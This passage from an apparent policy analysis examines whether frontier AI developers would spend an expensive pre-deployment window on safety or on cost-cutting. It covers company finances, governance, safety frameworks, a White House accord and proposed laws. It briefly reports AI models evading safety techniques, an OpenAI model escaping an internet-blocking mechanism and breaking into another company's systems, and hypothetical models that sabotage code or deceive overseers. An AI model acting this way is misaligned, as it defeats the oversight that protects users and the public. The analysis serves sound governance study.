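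Human-level AI could follow a different pattern, because sales may jump when its cost falls below a human wage. The new customers would be employers using it to replace or add to their staff, so both developers could gain at once. If the joint gain rose from 2 to 20 per cent a month as the cost approached the wage, the hazard needed to make pacing worthwhile would rise from 1 to 10 per cent a month. The developers might hold back while their systems cost $600 an hour but abandon the agreement at $150, just before the systems came into wide use.

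## Reading what investors expect and what they can enforce

A developer that holds back at $150 an hour gives up sales its investors were counting on. Investors can respond by refusing to put in more money or by using whatever legal control they have over the directors. Suppliers and lenders can hold the developer to its contracts. A company can be well protected against one of these pressures and exposed to another. The registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 covers all of them in unusual detail.

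### Needing new money

A developer that spends more than it earns has to raise more money from investors every year or so. A human-level system at $600 an hour would bring in little from ordinary employers, but investors would probably pay for the prospect of the same system at $100 an hour if they could see its cost falling. The developer would then have a reason to start cutting the cost early, to have progress to show at the next funding round. But investors can press only for what they know about, and American securities law doesn't generally require a company to announce an unreleased product.

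The two leading developers were in very different positions in late 2026. The Anthropic figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and The Next Web reported the OpenAI figures in November.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
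| Result as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

Adjusted results leave out some costs, and the two companies may leave out different ones. Anthropic mainly leaves out share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. With those included, it made an operating loss of $567 million.

OpenAI's growth had also slowed. The Wall Street Journal put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although the company says it is growing rapidly. If OpenAI kept losing $10.9 billion a quarter, it would need about $29 billion to get through the eight months in which the $600 system stays too expensive. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, cites market reports that OpenAI had lowered the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, which would cover five and a half months. OpenAI also has money from earlier rounds,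 so it wouldn't necessarily run out, but it might well be negotiating with investors during those eight months, and sales of a cheaper system would be an obvious thing to promise them.

Anthropic has much less need to ask investors for money. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), raising $79 billion before fees. Together, these come to about $226 billion.

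Selling shares to the public brings a different pressure, because the price moves every day and a fall makes it harder to raise more money or attract staff who are partly paid in shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors might value the company less because of its legal duty to weigh public benefit against profit. The IPO price doesn't show whether they did. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, but three weeks earlier people expected $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

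Google depends least on outside investors. Its parent company, Alphabet, made more than $130 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising, and can put that into AI, though Axios reports that even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Google could afford to wait, or it could try to avoid waiting by selling an expensive system below cost. If it charged $100 an hour for a system that costs $600 an hour to run, it would lose $500 an hour. Replacing 10,000 engineers for a year takes about 20 million hours, so Google would lose $10 billion, which it could afford. Replacing a million engineers would lose it $1 trillion. Google could therefore subsidize its first customers, but it would still need to lower the running cost to reach most employers.

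### Contracts already signed

Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, by the time it amended its filing on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). 吕 reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months to September 2027, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Some $213.8 billion of the total is less firm, because the contracts have termination rights or depend on conditions such as a partner finding finance. Tully found that 70 per cent of the value of seven contracts, worth $630 billion in total, was non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay that share whether or not it uses the chips.

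Anthropic's customers have promised far less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in the filing, to generate the cash its own commitments require.

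On these figures, a company in this position could afford to hold a system back for eight months. Suppose Anthropic had the $600 system, kept it off the market, and went on selling its existing models at the third-quarter rate. Over a year it would take in about $68 billion. It would owe $70 billion for compute and spend perhaps $23 billion on everything else, which is the third-quarter rate without the donation charge. The shortfall would be about $25 billion a year, or $16 billion over eight months. If customers left for a rival and revenue halved at once, the eight-month shortfall would be about $39 billion, which is still small compared with $226 billion.

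This rough calculation assumes that Anthropic buys no compute beyond what it has already signed for, counts pay in shares as cash, and leaves out what happens afterwards. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year, so revenue would have to roughly double to cover them and today's other costs. Anthropic can pay for an eight-month delay, but not if the delay permanently drives away its customers.

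A fixed bill also changes how much a developer gains from cutting costs. Using less compute for each task doesn't lower the payment on a non-cancellable contract, so the developer gains only if it uses the freed chips for research or for more work it can sell. It can stop renting short-term compute, though, so using less of that does save money. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half its spending on compute and infrastructure, and says this compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. While it relies on short-term compute, each efficiency gain lets it drop its most expensive chips first. Anthropic expects long-term capacity to replace these chips as that capacity comes into service, and the saving will then shrink.

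The same logic slightly favors safety research. When the developer has already paid for a chip and no customer is using it, running a safety test on it costs almost nothing extra. A company that had reserved chips for a human-level system nobody could yet afford might have many such chips. But capability researchers would want them too, and so would customers of the older models if compute were still scarce.

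Some of Anthropic's backers have agreed to wait for their money. The chip maker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9 per cent interest a year, or 13 per cent if issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9 per cent, a note grows by about 6 per cent in eight months. Anthropic would therefore pay Broadcom little cash while Anthropic's system was too expensive to sell, but would have a larger debt later.

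Google's terms could constrain Anthropic sooner, because Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic redacted those targets in the published contract. If keeping a system off the market made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose that funding when its revenue was already low. Google also competes with Anthropic and supplies much of its compute.

In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Bank of England had warned that borrowing for AI, including through arrangements like these, was adding to risks in the global financial system. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. According to 吕, Anthropic tells investors that some partners rely on outside lenders to build its capacity, and that tighter credit could delay that capacity, shrink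 it or make it more expensive. That would lengthen the period when human-level AI is expensive, but a developer short of cash would also have more reason to put its staff on cost reduction and less compute to spare for safety research.

### Control over the directors

Anthropic's directors have legal room to delay a product for safety. Because the company is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could defend waiting for safety tests to finish as part of that duty, but could probably also defend rushing the product out, by arguing that the company has to stay at the frontier to do any good. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets shareholders sue over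 this balance, but not the people who might be harmed. In a listed public benefit corporation, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Ordinary shareholders have little say in choosing directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors, so the investors who bought shares in November could not outvote them even if they all voted together. Many of Anthropic's strategic business partners hold a class of shares that normally has no vote. Because the trust can choose most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and lets it opt out of some rules on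 independent directors (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

The trust may be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it, and as leaving the founders largely in charge of the company until enough of them leave. He thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, it is mainly the founders who would decide whether to make human-level AI cheaper or safer while it is expensive. They hold shares in the company but also take AI's dangers seriously. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

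Founder control protects the company from impatient shareholders but not from rivals, and a founder may mind losing to rivals far more than a pension fund would. The founders could use their freedom to wait eight months, or to spend heavily on the next model when shareholders would prefer a cheaper product.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint the directors of OpenAI's business and remove them at any time. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, when the foundation held about 26 per cent of it and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Share sales since then have probably diluted both stakes. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced at the time, the directors must consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee can halt a release. On paper, this is stricter than a duty to balance, because the directors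 are not supposed to consider shareholders' returns at all in those decisions.

Investors who don't control the board can still attach conditions to their money. In 2025, OpenAI accepted a SoftBank commitment of up to $40 billion that could have fallen to as little as $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. While human-level AI is still expensive, an investor could set a similar condition, such as releasing half the money only when the human-level system goes on general sale. The safety committee could still refuse to release the system, but the company would know how much money it would go without as a result.

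Alphabet has no comparable trust or foundation. But its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes, so outside shareholders would also struggle to force the company to change course.

### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

The case for expecting quick cost cuts is strongest for a developer with OpenAI's finances. OpenAI loses more than it earns, its growth has slowed, and a cheaper system would reduce its losses and help it raise money. Anthropic also faces price pressure. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Lower running costs would let it absorb such cuts without losing its margin.

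Shareholders also stand to lose money from an accident. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, each percentage point of risk that a disaster destroys it costs them $15 billion on average. They should therefore accept an eight-month delay that costs $16 billion and does no other harm if it lowers that risk by just over one percentage point. The company probably couldn't buy insurance instead, because Anthropic warns in the filing that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either.

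That comparison makes waiting look easier than it is. If investors decided during the delay that Anthropic had lost its lead, and its shares fell by 10 per cent, they would lose $150 billion, and the delay would have to reduce the risk by ten percentage points to be worth it. A rival might also cause the disaster while Anthropic waited. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they have no financial reason to care about most of the harm a very large catastrophe would do to other people.

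The risk warnings are weak evidence that a company would wait. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques. Companies publish such warnings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, and they can describe a danger fully without spending anything to reduce it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal business. An investor who bought shares on that description might object more to a long delay than one who had been told to expect it.

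Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the only step Anthropic will take alone to pace frontier development is to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it wants other measures to apply to the whole industry. Yet Anthropic did delay training its next model by several weeks in late November. According to 杨's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因*, Anthropic's policy head Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark had already raised the worry about slowing alone in June, before the filing. They wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but warned that whoever carries on while others pause may take the lead. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic expects to lose without AI that improves AI, the company would be reluctant to take chips from research, even with $226 billion available.

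Anthropic and Google would probably have enough money to last through an eight-month window, and no outside shareholder could easily force them to hurry. If they rushed to cut costs or build the next model, competition and their leaders' ambitions would explain it better than anything investors can enforce. OpenAI's directors have at least as much legal freedom to wait, but the company has less money.

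### Signs in a developer's accounts and governance papers

The most useful figure is the number of months a developer could continue if its revenue stopped growing. This can be estimated by dividing its cash, short-term investments and available credit by its monthly shortfall, including payments about to fall due. If the result is shorter than the time human-level AI is expected to stay expensive, the developer will be asking for money while its system is still too expensive to sell. The dates on which its commitments fall due and the share it can cancel are more informative than the total.

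Revenue per dollar of compute shows the pressure on costs. Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to figures 吕 reports, about $1.72 in the third. A further fall, together with heavy use of short-term compute, would give managers a strong reason to move engineers to cost reduction. A sharp rise in research compute without a new product could mean that the company is using a costly system in-house.

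Changes between versions of a filing can reveal more than the filing itself. In its November amendment, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. 吕 explains that, under this definition, AI makes one year's progress equal to two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic had not concluded that any existing model met the definition. Without the amendment, outsiders would have had little way to learn that the company thought its in-house use of AI might soon do so.

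The relevant contract terms are those that make funding depend on revenue, a release date or the delivery of chips. A revenue target matters most if it falls due while human-level AI is still expensive, but companies often black out the amount and the date. In the governance documents, the power to choose directors gives less direct control over a release than the power to stop it, because new directors take time to appoint and may have little time to learn what the system can do. Who can change the rules also matters. A trust that founders and employees can overrule protects a delay only while they agree with it, and many of them will own shares that could be worth more if the system goes on sale.

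## Testing whether a safety promise would hold during the window

If outside shareholders can't easily make a developer hurry, its earlier promises could help decide how it uses an expensive system. A promise costs little while the developer has no human-level system to hold back. It becomes costly once the $600 system works and a rival is two months behind. Five questions help to judge whether it would last:

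1. Does it name an amount of compute, staff or days?
2. What triggers it?
3. Who checks that the developer keeps it?
4. What does breaking it cost?
5. Does it lapse if a rival moves ahead?

A promise to take safety seriously sets no minimum, so a developer could keep it by hiring one more researcher. A promise that takes effect only at release doesn't cover the months of in-house use before then. If nobody outside checks, the developer can break its promise without anyone knowing, and if the penalty is less than a day's sales, it may break the promise even if it expects to be caught.

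The fifth question has no simple right answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep to a slower pace because each will race if the other does, so a promise that lapses when a rival races can support restraint on both sides. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. A developer that could drop its safeguards on suspicion alone would probably drop them early.

### OpenAI's pledge of compute

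In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or most of the total at the end. The promise also covered only a share of the compute secured by one date, which becomes a smaller part of the total as the company grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled in 2025 alone, so even the full 20 per cent would have been less than 5 per cent of its capacity by the end of that year.

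People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received close to 20 per cent, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that May, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four years. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

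OpenAI had the chips to keep its pledge. About three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 went to research and training, so the team seems to have lost compute to other research more than to customers. The pledge applied whatever rivals did, and no trigger had to be met first. It was weak because nobody outside OpenAI could check how much compute the team got, and because OpenAI lost only some staff and got some bad press when it broke the promise.

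### What safety frameworks allow when rivals take fewer precautions

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for the tests and safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

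By October 2024 the exception covered ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally." It has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. TIME reported in February that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it led the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. A developer with the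 only human-level system would meet the first condition, but perhaps for only two months.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

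To comply with its old policy, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. It then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where complying might have cost much more. That is a poor sign for any promise about the window, because such a promise would also become costly only when it began to apply.

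One threshold in the current policy depends on price. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. If a researcher costs $500 an hour, the limit is $2,500. The $600 system would qualify at once if it could do all of their work, but a system at Ord's $10,000 an hour would not qualify for about seven months, even if prices fell tenfold a year. An alternative test with no price limit closes much of this gap. Anthropic will also treat research as automated if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase.

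If Anthropic passes the threshold, it plans to respond with more ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, and closer study of its models' behaviour, but it isn't obliged to stop. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, but a two-month lead could begin and end between reports.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has built or released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Two companies with this clause couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other until none were left, because each would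 have to stay more protective than the other. But if a rival had almost no safeguards, a company could meet that condition with very few of its own.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The clause doesn't require the company to confirm what a rival has done or to announce a change. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale in-house use of models that could speed up AI research, which made the framework more relevant to an expensive system.

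All these clauses depend on knowing what rivals are doing, which is hardest while an expensive system is still in-house. OpenAI's clause requires confirmation that a rival has dropped its safeguards, so if OpenAI can't confirm this, its own safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's additional commitments require confidence that a rival has kept its safeguards, so they don't take effect if Anthropic lacks that confidence.

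### The White House accord

Leaders of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

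The controls apply during training, so they would cover a system that was still too expensive to sell. The accord also provides for more checking than OpenAI's compute pledge did. But the auditor's job is to check whether the controls work, and a developer with good controls could still put nearly all its staff on cutting costs.

The accord is voluntary, and breaking it carries no penalty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start". The accord also doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects its audits to reduce risk only through better safety work.

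The accord may not change much, even on safety controls. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories already had several of the practices in place. Existing controls had also failed when an OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and then broke into another company's systems.

### What Anthropic did in November 2026

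Two months after signing, Anthropic announced measures, some with specific durations. The company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make later models more capable.

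In an essay quoted by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up most of a two-month lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so most of the work toward the next model does too.

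The estimate suggests that the delay slowed capability only slightly, but it also means that Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its lead. Developers are more likely to keep a promise when they lose little by keeping it. The delay may also improve safety more than it slows capability. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work.

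The first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. Inference staff are the most likely to cut running costs, so this is some evidence that a leading developer will move staff from cost reduction to safety while rivals are close. But Anthropic did this when it had no human-level system to make cheaper, and Amodei hasn't said how many people came from each team.

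Investors didn't object to the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market next opened, although a delay in pre-training wouldn't reduce sales for months. The promise to pause general release costs more, because customers could already be paying for the models held back. The pause also has no fixed end, since Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough.

Outside evaluators, including METR, have employee-like access at Anthropic and could notice if it ignored these measures. But Anthropic granted that access voluntarily and could withdraw it. The company is also free to end the 14-day experiment. In Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule would.

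### A waiting period set by law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that American law should require much of this from every frontier developer. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, along with government power to block training or release. He also proposes making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He rejects a full halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

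The AI Futures Project modelled how much each wait would delay two milestones if it applied to every improvement in the models. The figures are medians from wide ranges.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

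These delays are much longer than the two to three days from postponing one training run, because the wait returns with each new model.

A 90-day wait would cover more than a third of the eight months in which the $600 system stays too expensive. During the wait, its developer couldn't use it for capability research, which may be its most profitable use, and most employers still couldn't afford it, so testing its safety would take fewer chips away from valuable work. Of the measures proposed so far, this one comes closest to producing the period of study Ord described.

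Cost reduction would be the main competing use for those chips. Amodei's rule concerns research that makes future frontier models more capable, and he lists making a chip's calculations more efficient among the mundane things AI has done for years. A developer could therefore use the 90 days to cut the system's cost. It is less clear whether the developer could use the system to train a smaller copy, and a law would have to settle that.

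The AI Futures Project has suggested a longer version, in which developers could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. With prices falling tenfold a year, the $600 system would become cheaper than an engineer before its developer could use it to build a successor. Customers might then get the system first, so the public would see what it could do before it sped up research.

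David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wouldn't suit the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

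Sacks's charge has some merit when applied to audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. It is weaker against the waiting period, which applies only to significantly more capable models and so burdens the leaders most. The reply about small models raises a problem for both sides, because exempting those models would ignore a real danger, while covering them would impose the costs Sacks describes.

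### What state laws can enforce

Three states have laws on large frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, normally every three months. That requirement matters most here because officials could receive two or three summaries while the $600 system was too expensive to sell.

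New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

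The California law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its published framework. But the company writes the framework itself, and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the framework lets the company lower its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, doing so is not a violation. The company also chooses what the framework covers. Anthropic, for example, addresses the state laws through a separate compliance framework, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments.

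The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Lawsuits could cost far more. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with AI legislation. But a lawsuit requires a victim, and spending too little on safety may hurt nobody for years.

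None of the three laws says how a developer must divide its compute or how fast it may go. All of the following could therefore change or end without breaking a law, apart from the legal duties themselves and whatever a company has put in a framework that a state enforces:

| Promise or rule | Amount | Trigger | Who checks | Cost of a breach | If a rival moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | None needed | Nobody outside | Lost staff, bad press | No exception |
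| Anthropic's framework (July 2026) | No compute share or delay | Dangerous abilities, automated research | Anthropic, sometimes outside reviewers | Mainly reputation | Industry-wide safeguards don't bind it alone |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | No compute share or delay | Dangerous abilities | Internal group, board committee | Reputation, possible state fine | May lower safeguards on three conditions |
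| Google DeepMind's framework (February 2025) | No compute share or delay | Dangerous abilities | Google DeepMind | Reputation, possible state fine | Adoption may depend on others |
| White House accord | None | Training or deploying a frontier model | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No penalty | No stated exception |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment below its standard | Anthropic, with evaluators inside | Reputation | Anthropic can end it |
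| Anthropic's research wait | 14 days | Each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic, with evaluators inside | Reputation | Anthropic can end it |
| Anthropic's release pause | No fixed length | Misuse filters below its standard | Anthropic, with evaluators inside | Reputation | Anthropic can end it |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | A significantly more capable model | Government agency | For the law to set | Still binds American developers |
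| State laws | No compute share or speed limit | Size of developer, serious incidents | State officials, auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation in New York | Still apply |

### Setting minimum shares of compute

Only OpenAI's pledge set aside compute for safety, and it failed because there was no way to check it. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring such a share by law. Developers would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, or donate that 25 per cent to outside safety organisations. They could use up to 5 per cent for capability research. Auditors with extensive access would check compliance. In the group's example, the rule starts once AI can fully automate software engineering, whatever that AI costs to run.

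This would be a large change. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026, so 25 per cent of all its compute would be at least four times as much. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of that year, well below 70 per cent.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents, but it also makes the model more useful to customers and to the developer's own researchers. The AI Futures Project expects most research to combine safety and capability work, and a regulator would know much less about that research than the company would. In its modelling, the group assumes that the 25 per cent for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent devoted to capability research,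 doubling the effective share for capability to 10 per cent.

Its solution is to make developers publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this compute for capability research would be paying for work its competitors could use, so it would have little reason to cheat. Gan's model supports this reasoning. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, however, publication takes time, and it also helps foreign rivals.

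A company also won't run safety experiments on its best code if publishing the research means revealing that code. It might use older or simpler systems instead and miss dangers in the newest one. The group would therefore start with a safety share of only 5 per cent, let companies keep details such as a model's design secret, and have auditors rule on further exceptions. It would raise the share to 25 per cent once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability research. Alternatively, the work could stay secret, and auditors would confirm that it is safety research and estimate what any capability findings are worth to the company.

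Under the two minimums, distillation would probably have to share the last 5 per cent of capacity with capability research, because it serves no customers and would rarely count as safety research. That would slow the method of cutting costs that uses the most compute, but batching and other engineering could continue. The 70 per cent minimum for customers, however, would encourage cost-cutting, because too few employers would pay $600 an hour to fill that much capacity. The developer would have to sell more of its older models or make the new one cheap enough to attract buyers.

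A national rule also wouldn't bind foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project also proposes a legal limit on each company's risk, which it says the government could relax if China sped up. The exception for competitors would then apply between countries.

Such a rule would have to be ready before the human-level system arrived. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposals pointed out that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and guessed that a new one would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Even a law that took a year would come too late to bind the developer of the $600 system, which would become cheaper than an engineer after eight months.

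## Estimating what safety work could achieve in the time

Even without a law, the developer of the $600 system could choose to spend much of its eight months on safety. The high price itself would help in some ways.

### Few copies and few dependent customers

When a system is expensive, few copies run, and people have time to deal with whatever goes wrong. Suppose each copy does something seriously harmful, such as sabotaging a customer's code, once in 100,000 hours of work. If 1,000 copies run around the clock, an incident happens about every four days, and a team can investigate each one before the next. With 100,000 copies, 24 incidents happen every day.

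The price also limits how much a thief could use a stolen model. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that somebody who stole the model's parameters would still have to pay for inference. Running 1,000 copies of the $600-an-hour system would cost $600,000 an hour.

These benefits require that harm grows with the number of copies and that the developer doesn't run many copies in-house. Some harms need only one copy. For example, producing a recipe for a pathogen once is as dangerous as producing it a thousand times.

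The developer can also test the system before customers depend on it. If it finds a serious fault while 20 firms are trying the system, it can withdraw it the same day. Once thousands of firms have laid off engineers, withdrawing the system would stop their work, and the developer would be tempted to leave it running and patch the fault later. Early testing helps only if the developer funds enough of it, is willing to act on a bad result, and tests a system similar to the one it eventually sells.

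### Warning leaders about broken cryptography

Ord's other hope was that leaders could see a powerful system before it spread. Something close to this happened in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers at each company, working separately, had tested unreleased models and found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods secret.

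On 2 December, before the public announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that are designed to withstand quantum computers and aren't affected by the weaknesses. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA and two other federal offices said in a calmer joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency advised most users to take a measured approach. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that he had been briefed and called the matter urgent. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible.

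This is good evidence that a warning from a developer can get a government to act quickly, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The companies chose to report what they had found, the danger was specific enough for British officials to confirm, and replacement standards already existed. By contrast, an official who learns that a human-level system sometimes deceives its overseers has no replacement to recommend.

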